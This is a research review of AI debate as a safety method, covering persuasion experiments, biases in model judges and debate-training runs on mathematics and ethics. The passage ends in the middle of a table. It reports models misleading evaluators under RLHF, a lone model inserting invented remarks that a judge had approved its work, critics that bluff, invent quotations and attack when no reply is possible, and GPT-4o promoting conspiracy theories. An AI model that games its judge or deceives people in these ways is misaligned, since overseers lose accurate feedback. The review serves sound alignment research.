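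Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading would be reassuring in an election campaign, but it doesn't help in debate training, where the judge votes as soon as the debate ends.

Neither experiment can show whether opinions moved towards the truth. Salvi and colleagues did have people argue both sides, but in the 2026 experiments every persuader argued for the proposal, so the results cannot show whether the opposite position would have been as easy to defend.

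### The same persuader, right and wrong

To measure how much being right helps a persuader, researchers need questions with known answers and persuaders who argue for both correct and incorrect ones. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. A human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet chatted with the quiz taker and argued for an answer chosen at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they were arguing for.

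| Persuader | Success with the correct answer | Success with the incorrect answer | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 46% | 43 points |
| Human | 85% | 35% | 50 points |

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders when arguing for either correct or incorrect answers, but its truth advantage was smaller because its lead over them was larger for incorrect answers. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 had a truth advantage of 57 points, compared with 62 for the human persuaders on the same types of question.

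These advantages came mostly from what the quiz takers already knew. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. On the study's separate measure of accuracy, averaged over correct and incorrect persuasion, people with a human persuader also got 70% right and people with Claude got 69%. The persuaders moved answers in both directions without making them more accurate overall. On a contested question, a truth advantage may therefore depend on judges holding the right opinion before anyone argues.

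Some quiz takers learned to distrust Claude. After a question on which they stayed at least 80% confident of the correct answer while Claude argued for the other one, their rate of agreement with Claude fell from 73% to 61%. People judging philosophical arguments rarely get such a clear chance to catch a persuader being wrong.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false according to an automated fact-check. In one of the four experiments, an ordinary version of GPT-4o that was allowed to lie raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when arguing against it. The difference in size between the two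 effects was not statistically significant.

The truth may have a small advantage that average belief doesn't show. In another of the experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, 16% of people who heard the case against a conspiracy theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Even so, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger.

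### Persuasion and accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gave an early warning about rewarding approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. The researchers used an imperfect reward of this kind to train models to answer questions and write programs, and the models learned to persuade evaluators even when their output was wrong. This happened less when the reward depended only on correctness. But human approval then rose only slightly or even fell, and on the question-answering task people often chose "unsure" because nothing had trained the model to explain its answers well.

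Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, examined the relationship between persuasion and accuracy on contested political issues. Their experiments involved 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 issues, and they used an automated system to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Most claims were accurate, but three ways of making a model more persuasive also made its claims less accurate:

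- Telling models to use facts and evidence changed opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to persuade. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims was 62% under this instruction and 78% under the others.
- A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.
- In a third method, a separate model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's mind most, and the chatbot sent that reply. Open models became 2.3 points more persuasive, and their share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points.

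The last method most resembles debate training because it selects arguments by their expected effect on a person. Accuracy fell slightly with this method. Khan and colleagues had used a similar selection method in debates and found that judges became more accurate, but their debaters had opponents and verified quotes.

The falsehoods themselves may not have persuaded people. When the 2025 researchers told a model to invent information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. The researchers suggest that inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims. The 2026 experiments fit this explanation, because the number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that a persuader had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. A training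 signal based on their reactions would reward a debater for making more claims and would do very little to discourage false ones.

Penalising false statements would help with some questions. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect fell to 4.6 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory but remained at 11.0 when it argued against one. In 15% of conversations, the model didn't make the case for the theory, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it presented the facts. In the rest, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, partly by selecting true facts and leaving out their context.

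The rule worked because the facts counted against most of the theories. But debaters arguing over whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient need few factual claims, so a ban on false statements would barely restrict either side.

### What judges reward

Models do most of the judging in debate training, and they respond to features of an argument other than its content. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues had 23 models rate 631 speeches on controversial topics from 1 to 5. Fifteen people had already rated each speech. The larger models mostly ranked the speeches as people did but gave lower scores, particularly to speeches written by older programs. One strong judge gave speeches by GPT-2, a 2019 model, about 1.5 on average, nearly two points below the human average.

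Sternlicht and colleagues then added speeches by GPT-4.1, and all five judges in this part of the study rated them above speeches by human experts. Nobody collected human ratings of the new speeches, so people might have disagreed. In their written reasons, the judges often mentioned coherence, clarity and strong arguments. The instructions asked them to assess an opening speech, and these are sensible criteria for that, but a speech can meet all of them and still defend the wrong side.

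Length can also sway a judge. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, reports a 17.3% preference for longer responses among model judges and a 12.9% preference among people. The models compared replies in a dialogue, so the preference may be weaker when two debaters have the same word limit. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), models ranked arguments from online debates. With simple instructions, they did best on short arguments, but better prompts reduced the effect of length.

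Evidence on which position judges favor is mixed. Carro and colleagues' judge usually favored the second speaker, while in *MTalk-Bench* Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly favored the response it saw first. A developer can cancel out a position preference by running each debate in both orders, but this does not remove a preference for a style that one debater uses more than the other.

The evidence on confident wording is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than the human persuaders did, and that these words were associated with success. In the 2026 experiments, however, the AI used fewer of them than people did and was still more persuasive. Other kinds of persuasive language can sway judges even in mathematics, where they could in principle check every line. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), researchers added persuasive language, such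 as appeals to emotion or authority, to incorrect solutions, and all 14 model judges tended to score the solutions higher.

### When an opponent can answer

Defenders of debate can reply that debate training gives each model an opponent of equal skill, which most of these experiments lacked. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants heard only one side, and Liu's quiz takers could answer Claude's arguments only from their own knowledge. Two copies of the same model can't both win 80% of their debates against each other, and if one can make dozens of claims in a few minutes, so can the other.

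A judge also knows that both debaters are arguing to win. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues in the experiment. A warning about both debaters should make a judge more careful, but it doesn't help her decide which one to believe.

Some direct evidence supports the reply. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, 12% of judges who began with a correct answer but little confidence in it gave it up after a debate, compared with 41% after consultancy. Costello and colleagues followed each conversation in favor of a conspiracy theory with a second one, in which the model admitted the deception and rebutted the false claims. With ordinary GPT-4o, belief in the theory fell to 3 points below where it had started. But the side arguing for the theory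 had no chance to respond, and participants had just learned that the model had misled them, so correcting their beliefs was much easier than winning a debate.

An opponent also needs enough rounds and time to answer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* includes a simplified model in which each debater reveals one relevant fact per round. If the answer depends on no more facts than there are rounds, either debater can reveal them all, and the debate ends with the correct answer. If it depends on even one more fact, the result can be as wrong as possible. Two debaters who each made 37 claims, the AI's average in the 2026 experiments, would give the judge 74 to consider. If refuting a claim takes longer than making one, many false claims will go unanswered.

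*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* is the most direct test of whether rhetoric sways judges when an opponent is present. The researchers wrote debates about who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side to include jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved votes by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. The four techniques had similar effects, but none was statistically significant on its own.

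A shift of that size matters because the correct side won only a little over half of the debates. People chose correctly 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers attribute this difference to speaking order, but every debate about a given story used the same order, so the two stories where the correct side spoke first may just have been easier than the other two.

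The experiment doesn't show whether an opponent can cancel the effect of rhetoric, because the researchers rewrote only one side's speeches and the other side had no chance to point out the jargon or name the fallacy. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges, which probably made the effect larger. One result hints that a reply could help. Judges who correctly identified the side using the technique voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges, but only 30% identified it.

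A better experiment would show some judges the original reply and others a new one, written by an opponent who had read the rhetoric. If the opponent can cancel the rhetoric's effect, the shift in votes should disappear in the second group. This test doesn't need an answer key because it counts votes for the side with the rhetoric, whether or not that side is correct. Researchers could therefore run it on contested propositions, adding the rhetoric to the yes side in half of the debates and to the no side in the other half.

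No published experiment appears to have done this. Salvi and colleagues used contested propositions, but the opponent was the person whose opinion they measured. Carro and colleagues had two debaters and a separate judge, but varied which side each debater took rather than how it argued.

Suppose someone ran the test on the question of the dying patient, and the side arguing yes won 60% of debates in plain language, 68% when it added jargon and the opponent couldn't respond, and 60% when the opponent could. The opponent's responses would have cancelled the entire effect of the jargon, but yes would keep its original lead whether or not that lead was justified.

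## Training debaters on problems with known answers

An inference-only experiment can show that jargon or length sways a judge, but only training can show whether a model will learn to exploit that weakness. To test this, researchers train models on problems with known answers, usually in mathematics. They calculate the reward from the judge's verdicts alone and use the answer key only to mark the model's work. This reproduces the situation of a developer who has no answer key, while letting the researchers see what that developer would miss.

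If the judge approves 60% of a model's answers at the start of training and 90% at the end, an answer key lets researchers tell whether the model is right more often or has only learned to win approval for wrong answers. Without the key, a developer would take the increase for progress. Arcadia Alignment, a group that began publishing research on debate in 2026, also argues for starting with checkable problems because a method that fails on them will almost certainly fail on problems that are harder to judge. Success on checkable problems is weaker evidence about the harder ones, because a judge of mathematics can redo the calculation.

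### Early training runs

In 2023 Ansh Radhakrishnan reported on debate training at Anthropic. Two copies of Claude 2 argued for opposite answers to questions about passages from the QuALITY dataset, which the judge could not read. Each wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. The argument for the judge's preferred answer received a reward equal to the strength of the preference, and the other received an equal penalty. The debaters became better at winning, but this did not clearly make the judge more accurate. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% as Radhakrishnan trained the judge alongside the debaters, but the judge's training used the correct answers.

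*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports a better result on the same test, with debaters that were not shown any correct answers. The debater was Llama 3 8B, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained to imitate human verdicts. At each turn the debater wrote two speeches for the same side, and the debate continued from both. Training made the model more likely to write the speech that left the judge more confident in its side. By the end the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate than when this stage of training began. Consultants trained in the same way produced no such gain.

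After training, the debaters also quoted almost twice as much from the passages, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. Arnesen and colleagues then showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which had not been used in training. The debaters that did best with the original judge also did best with GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that the consultants had learned tricks specific to one judge.

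Rebutting the other side contributed little to these results. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading speeches by two consultants who argued opposite sides without seeing each other's. The experiment also assigned the sides, so it measured how well the judge chose between two answers, not whether the model itself would give better answers. The 2026 experiments let the model choose its own answers.

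### Picking the best of many samples

Full training runs are expensive, and Arcadia Alignment imitates them by selecting from a large pool of samples. For each problem, a model writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker judge reads every combination and gives the probability that the solution is correct. The researchers then calculate what would happen if the proposer drew n solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and kept the one the judge scored highest. If N solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the proposer ends up with the solution ranked r with probability

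(r/N)<sup>n</sup> − ((r − 1)/N)<sup>n</sup>.

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the proposer picks the judge's favorite 18% of the time, compared with 2% if it drew only one. The critic instead keeps the critique that leaves the solution with the lowest score. Raising n for either role simulates training that role harder, so the researchers can vary the strength of each role separately.

Researchers tested debate on 28 problems with known answers, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge. On programming problems with no critic, selecting the solutions the judge scored highest raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. On grid puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic removed the decline in accuracy on programming problems, but it made almost no difference whether the critic used the most damaging of ten critiques or a random one. In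 a follow-up comment, one of the researchers found that most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores over them, which reduces noise, and little came from picking the harshest.

These results do not rule out a benefit from training the critic. The estimates become noisier as selection gets stronger, and there are only 28 problems. Selection also works on one problem at a time, whereas a model in training can discover a trick on one problem and use it on all the others.

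A stronger critic did do better on some of the programming problems. One problem was to find how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer's program used a formula that matched the example in the question. In a weak critique, the critic tested several small cases and concluded that the formula was right each time by accident, which left the judge 59% sure of the program. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated that the true value for two arms of length one was 4, while the formula gives 6, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

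The true value is 5. The first step reaches the end of one arm, and getting from there to the end of the other takes four more steps on average. The program was wrong, so the judge was right to reject it, but the critic won with a calculation that was also wrong.

### Harsh critics and a weak judge

Another group of researchers trained debaters with full reinforcement learning in 2026. The proposer and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and they debated competition mathematics problems before a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. In the short version, the proposer gave a solution and the critic assessed it. In the long version, each then spoke once more, in the same order. The researchers compared debate with two single-model baselines, one rewarded by the same judge and one rewarded for correct answers.

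The share of correct answers rose in every run. With the weak judge, debate produced a higher share than training a single model on the judge's rewards and a lower share than training one on true answers, as the researchers had hoped. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it had found a mistake. In the long version, it often began by agreeing that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge was rejecting more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly when a copy of Qwen was the judge.

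The answers probably kept improving while the verdicts got worse because training compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the critic's attacks leave the judge accepting 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones. If half of the attempts are correct, the average reward, which serves as the baseline, is 0.06. Correct solutions then score 0.04 above the baseline on average, and incorrect ones 0.04 below. The model still learns to prefer correct solutions, even though the judge rejects 90% of them. It would stop learning this if the attacks left the judge accepting correct and incorrect solutions at the same rate.

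The evidence comes from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the lone model. They blame the harsh critiques on the rules, which gave the critic the last word and no reason to be honest. Possible remedies include penalizing critiques that the proposer can show to be baseless and having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

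### A larger experiment at Google DeepMind

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported runs with more capable models and harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They say Qwen had almost mastered its problems before training, which left little to learn about solving or judging them. In their own experiment, one round of training works as follows.

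1. Alice receives a problem, reasons in private and writes a solution that ends with a final answer.
2. Bob reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique. The limit is 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and he loses reward in proportion to any excess.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and votes on whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times, independently.
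4. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob's is the rest.
5. The training algorithm updates the model, using about half of the examples to improve Alice's solutions and half to improve Bob's critiques.

Alice and Bob are the same model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, given different instructions. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays frozen during training. When Kenton and colleagues had the judge solve the held-out problems itself, it got 67% right. The debater's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one for most of the run.

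They made the same two comparisons as the Qwen researchers, with a lone Alice rewarded either by the judge or for matching the answer key. This table shows the highest accuracy each kind of training reached on problems the model had not trained on.

| Training | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lone model, rewarded by the judge | 72.63% |
| Debate, rewarded by the judge | 74.74% |
| Lone model, rewarded for true answers | 77.30% |

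True answers were worth 4.67 points more than the judge's verdicts on a lone model, and debate gained 2.11 of those points. The share of the gap that debate recovered is therefore

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 45%.

This percentage is less certain than it looks because the gap is small and the figure for true answers comes from a single run. If that run had peaked at 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the same gain of 2.11 points would be about 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues also treated several attempts at one problem as independent, which they acknowledge overstates the certainty of their statistics.

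The more important difference appeared after the peak. The lone model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, whereas with debate, accuracy stayed close to its highest level. Only a developer with the answer key could obtain the lone model's 72.63%, because doing so requires knowing when to stop training. A developer without the key would probably train for too long and end up with a worse model. The two points in the table therefore understate the practical advantage of debate, although debate also took longer to reach its peak.

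Self-play could also cycle, with honest and dishonest strategies alternately gaining the advantage. Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by having Alice from one stage of training debate Bob from another. Bob improved for roughly the first quarter of the run and Alice for the first 40%. After that the win rates were fairly stable, with no clear sign of cycling.

### Measuring whether the judge has been fooled

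To track judge hacking, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the answer key. Let TP be the number of correct answers the judge accepts and TN the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. The coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

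It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong. In the following invented example, 70 of 100 answers are correct.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | Judge's accuracy | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.70 | 80% | 0.52 |
| After judge hacking | 69 of 70 | 28 of 30 | 0.97 | 71% | 0.14 |

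The judge's accuracy falls by only 9 points, because accuracy overstates the performance of a judge who accepts nearly everything. The coefficient falls much further, because the verdicts now barely distinguish wrong answers from right ones. In the real runs, the coefficient declined steadily for the lone model and stayed stable for much longer with debate. It also detects a judge who rejects too many answers, which can happen when the critic is hostile.

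### What the models learned

The lone model learned to impersonate the judge, writing comments in the middle of its solutions as if the judge or an opponent had already checked the work and found it convincing. It did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The real judge became less careful over the same period, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

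In one example, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, one at a time, and the secretary types whichever is on top. Letter 8 is done by lunch. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters? Alice saw that any combination of the first seven letters might still be in the pile. She then assumed that letter 9 would be typed first after lunch, which gives 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 orders. But letter 9 might arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary might have typed it already. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 has k + 2 possibilities, which gives a correct total of 704. Alice never checked her assumption, and she filled the rest of her solution with invented remarks in which Bob, who took no part in this run, failed to find a flaw and the judge found the logic clean. The actual judge repeated her reasoning and voted for her.

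Alice stopped doing this when she had a real Bob to answer her, though she still took shortcuts. Bob partly learned to do what a critic should. In one debate, Alice minimized an expression by giving a quantity the lowest value her method allowed. Bob pointed out in well under 100 words that no positive numbers produce that value, and the judge confirmed this and rejected her answer.

He also learned to quibble about wording and to bluff. When Alice correctly solved a problem about a geometric sequence, Bob accused her of using the rule for such sequences in a contradictory way. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection. In most runs, Bob's instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but he was rewarded only when Alice lost. By the end he rarely conceded, just as when he was instructed to argue against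 her.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to hide a mistake in her solution and give a wrong answer. At first she did, though she sometimes revealed the deception by writing that she was supposed to be wrong. Training then taught her to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, apparently because that was the easier way to win. This happened with or without Bob, so it isn't evidence for debate in particular. A model that had learned to deceive without being told to might also be harder to change than one following a prompt.

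### Why critics need a word limit

When Kenton and colleagues tried debate without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew steadily longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge favored long critiques whatever they contained. In a post about the work, they add that accuracy then collapsed. This is probably because Alice's reward is 0 for correct and incorrect solutions alike if Bob wins all eight votes on every problem, so she has nothing to learn from. The harsh critics in the Qwen experiment did less damage, presumably because the judge there still accepted correct solutions somewhat more often than incorrect ones.

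The rules also give Bob an advantage, because he reads Alice's solution before he writes and can criticize whatever looks weakest, while she has to prepare for every critique he might make. Limiting him to 150 words or fewer was enough to balance the game, and results were similar for all three limits, though at 150 words he became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

A word limit is a crude remedy because it restricts good critiques as well as bad ones. A critic who finds a subtle error may need several paragraphs to explain it to a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues would like a better way to restrain Bob. They think debate training with current models will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters somehow.

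### Extra rounds, draws and frozen critics

In preliminary runs with the normal judge, letting Alice reply to the critic showed no benefit, even though a reply might seem to protect against bluffing. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. Without a critic, the model hacked this weaker judge very quickly. A critique slowed the decline, and a critique followed by a rebuttal slowed it further. With the rebuttal, Alice became almost as accurate as she had been in ordinary debates with the normal judge.

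The debates were unpleasant to read. Bob relied mainly on bluffs in front of the weakened judge, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and claiming that she had misread the problem. Alice accused him in capital letters in her rebuttal. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading all three speeches than after reading only two.

In Arcadia Alignment's tests, rebuttals improved accuracy on programming problems and grid puzzles but reduced it on proofs written for Lean, a program that checks mathematics. Rebuttals seem most useful when the judge is too weak to do the work alone but can still follow a reply to an objection.

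In preliminary runs, debates with a frozen critic, meaning an existing model that did not train alongside Alice, did no better than the lone model. The debates with draws mentioned earlier did no better either. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn together with the proposer. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, however, an ordinary critic worked as well as one selected for its strength. The results may differ because Alice can learn over a long training run which kinds of mistake a frozen critic always misses, but can't do so when researchers only pick her best solution to each problem. Nobody has yet compared trained and frozen critics in enough full training runs to settle this.

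### Whether it matters how the critic wins

Developers can worry less about Bob's behavior because, after training, they keep only Alice's first answer and users never see what Bob writes. In their post, Kenton and colleagues compare him to a defence attorney, who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, Bob may lie as long as Alice's answers improve. The experiments support this view. In the Qwen runs, Alice became more accurate even while the critic was condemning everything. When Kenton and colleagues told Bob to mislead a weakened judge, the judge made more mistakes, but Alice's accuracy rose about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob.

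The opposing view is that a critic who wins by bluffing shows that the reward is unsound, even if it has done no harm so far. Kenton and colleagues also have some evidence for this view. They trained a separate Bob with the answer key, rewarding him whenever the judge reached the correct verdict. He improved only slowly, but when they rewarded him for correctly saying whether Alice was right, he learned to do it reasonably well. He could recognize the truth much more easily than he could get the judge to accept it, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or its verdicts were too random to learn from. Such a judge gives Bob little incentive to choose true objections over effective ones.

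To tell whether Bob's bluffs harm training, a developer has to mark Alice's answers against an answer key, which is possible in mathematics. Suppose the judge would normally accept 60% of sound answers and 40% of unsound ones. If Bob's bluffs halve both figures, to 30% and 20%, training still favors sound answers and the bluffing is harmless. But suppose his bluffs work best against careful answers with many qualifications, and sound answers tend to be like that. The judge might then accept only 15% of sound answers and 20% of unsound ones, and training would favor the unsound ones.

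Without an answer key, the developer would have to judge the debates by how Bob argues. Some failures would still be obvious, such as Bob winning every debate with longer and longer critiques. It would be much harder to know whether a 150-word limit had solved the problem, because Kenton and colleagues confirmed that by checking Alice's accuracy against the key. A limit that suits competition problems might also be too short for a serious objection to a moral argument, and the developer couldn't tell from the votes that good objections were missing.

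Judges also find it harder to reject bluffs in ethics than in math. The judge could dismiss Bob's complaint about the geometric sequence by doing the algebra. But if Alice argues that a doctor may lie to a dying patient, and Bob declares in bold type that her argument is fatally flawed because it treats the patient as a child, the judge can't check his claim by calculation. Bob may have identified what is wrong with such a lie, or he may have found a phrase that wins votes against any argument for sparing people distress.

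If what Bob learned is only a phrase, he will probably use it widely. Kenton and colleagues found that a model's skill at winning reward from the judge carried over to new problems better than its skill at winning reward based on true answers, especially when it trained on fewer problems. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. A weakness that Bob discovers in debates about doctors could therefore earn him votes in debates about factory farming or population ethics.

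Alice and Bob are the same model, so what Bob learned in training remains after his speeches are discarded. Alice's solutions did not show his worst habits in these runs, but Kenton and colleagues scored only her final answers and leave any effect of debate training on deception or persuasion to later work. In mathematics, a correct final answer is valuable even if the reasoning behind it is poor. But someone who asks whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient learns little from "yes" and has to rely on the argument that comes with it, and these experiments did not score Alice's arguments.

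## Training by debate where there is no answer key

Kenton and colleagues had an answer key, so they could tell that debate had made Alice better at mathematics. A developer who wants her to reason well about whether to lie to dying patients has no such key. The developer can either train her through debates on mathematics, programming and other checkable problems, and hope that what she learns carries over to ethics, or train her through debates on the ethical questions themselves.

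Carry-over requires that debate on checkable problems teach general habits, such as looking for counterexamples and admitting gaps, and not just algebra or the tastes of one judge. Direct training requires that the judge's verdicts favor better reasoning about ethics, and go on favoring it once the debaters have learned what the judge likes. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) expresses this second requirement as

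∇E[J] · v > 0,

where J is the judge's score, ∇E[J] is the change to the model that raises its expected score fastest, and v is the direction of change that would make the model more accurate. If the product is positive, a small update that pleases the judge also makes the model slightly more accurate. If it is negative, the same update makes the model slightly less accurate. In mathematics, researchers can find the sign by marking the model's answers as training goes on. For the dying patient, they would first have to decide whether v points towards the truth or towards what people would endorse on reflection.

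### Hoping that good habits carry over

*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), for example, trains a model on problems with checkable answers. The model tries each problem several times and earns +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The researchers keep the problems on which its answers differ, and also train it to choose between conflicting answers, as it will need to do when other models challenge it.

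Current models that learned much of their reasoning on checkable problems also give usable answers to looser questions, such as which experiment a researcher should run next. This gives some reason to expect that reasoning skills will carry over to open questions. If they continue to do so, developers will get some competence on those questions without debate. Debate then matters only if it makes the carry-over more reliable at a cost developers can afford.

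Training by debate takes considerable computing resources. To keep training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value. Using separate models for Alice and Bob would also have doubled the memory required. Suppose that ordinary training leaves Alice with sound arguments on 80 out of 100 ethical questions, and that debate raises this to 85 with twice the computation. A developer might gladly accept that, but can't measure either number without someone to judge which arguments are sound. The evidence that current models generalise has the same weakness in ethics, because people also find an answer usable if the model has only learned to sound sensible.

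Kenton and colleagues call transfer to subjects without verifiable answers the most critical open question about their work. They expect a model judge to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from flattering or plausible arguments when there is no "objective truth anchor". In mathematics, their judge voted on Alice's final answer, which could be right even if her reasoning was flawed. When the judge found a flaw, it therefore had to calculate the answer itself, which is impossible for a moral question.

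Some of the habits that carry over may be bad. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), which studies models that reason about images as well as text, points out that rewarding correct answers can also reward reasoning that doesn't support them. A model trained this way could learn to settle on an answer first and then write plausible reasoning that appears to lead to it.

Elasky and colleagues also describe transfer as a hypothesis that their experiments do not test, and add that more accurate verdicts do not guarantee a better model after training. They hope that debate can break a vague judgement into smaller claims that a judge can assess more reliably, such as whether an experiment has a confound or a research proposal relies on an unstated causal assumption. This approach is promising for disputes about evidence, but less so for moral debates that end in a contested intuition.

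### Scoring arguments by their relations to one another

An early attempt to reward argument on open questions used no judge. In the online book *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues describe ArgRank, a three-step algorithm that scores debaters by how their statements support or contradict one another.

1. A language model trained to recognise when one sentence implies another compares every pair of statements. If it gives implication a score of s and contradiction a score of c, the support that one statement lends the other is e<sup>s</sup> ÷ (e<sup>s</sup> + e<sup>c</sup>). This is near 1 for strong support, near 0 for an attack and 0.5 for a neutral relation.
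2. PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages, gives each statement an authority. A statement has high authority if other statements with high authority support it.
3. Each debater's score is the average authority of their statements, scaled so that all the debaters' scores add up to 1.

Suppose Alice and Bob each make two statements. Alice's statements support each other at 0.9, Bob's are neutral towards each other at 0.5, and each statement supports the other side's statements at 0.1. With PageRank's usual settings, Alice scores 0.58 and Bob 0.42. She could get that lead by making the same claim twice in different words, since a statement implies its paraphrase.

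Bricman and colleagues used these scores to train a model called DebateGPT by self-play. A program set the number of debaters and rounds at random, the model wrote every debater's lines, and ArgRank supplied the rewards. Each debate could also include neutral statements of fact, so that debaters gained by agreeing with them. Some debaters' rewards also depended on another debater's score. For example, a debater with a score of 0.8 against an opponent's 0.2 might receive 1.1 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.82. Bricman and colleagues expected DebateGPT to become skilled at motivated reasoning, arguing for whichever side it was playing. They hoped that having the model argue against itself would show which positions are easiest to defend.

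Bricman and colleagues' own test of the first step gave poor results. They wrote 100 valid inferences of the form "if the dog detects an intruder, it barks; it does not bark; so it has not detected an intruder" and 100 invalid ones that look similar. They measured how well models of different sizes separated the two groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The smallest model scored about 0.7 and the largest about 0.48. When they rearranged the sentences so that, for instance, dogs barked when there was no intruder, every model did about as well as guessing. They concluded that the models were responding to how sensible the sentences sounded rather than to whether the inferences were valid.

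Rewarding coherence is reasonable in ethics, where there may be little else to appeal to. But a scorer that tracks what sounds sensible will undervalue a valid argument for a surprising conclusion. For example, Alice's three premises about population ethics imply that world Z is better than world A, but the scorer would probably rate them as giving that claim little support.

### Checking the critic's objection

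Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, kept an outside check but used it sparingly. Their method, reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, is for long answers that have to meet many requirements, such as a biography that should get every fact right or a program that should handle every possible input. Checking every requirement is slow or impossible, so a critic names the one that the answer is most likely to fail, and an external validator tests it. If the answer fails, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0. If it passes, the rewards are reversed. Both learn from these rewards.

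In one experiment, versions of the open model Qwen3 wrote biographies. The validator searched Wikipedia for the fact that the critic doubted. The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies written by the 8-billion-parameter version.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Checks used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65% | – |
| Reward from a fixed scoring model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72% | – |
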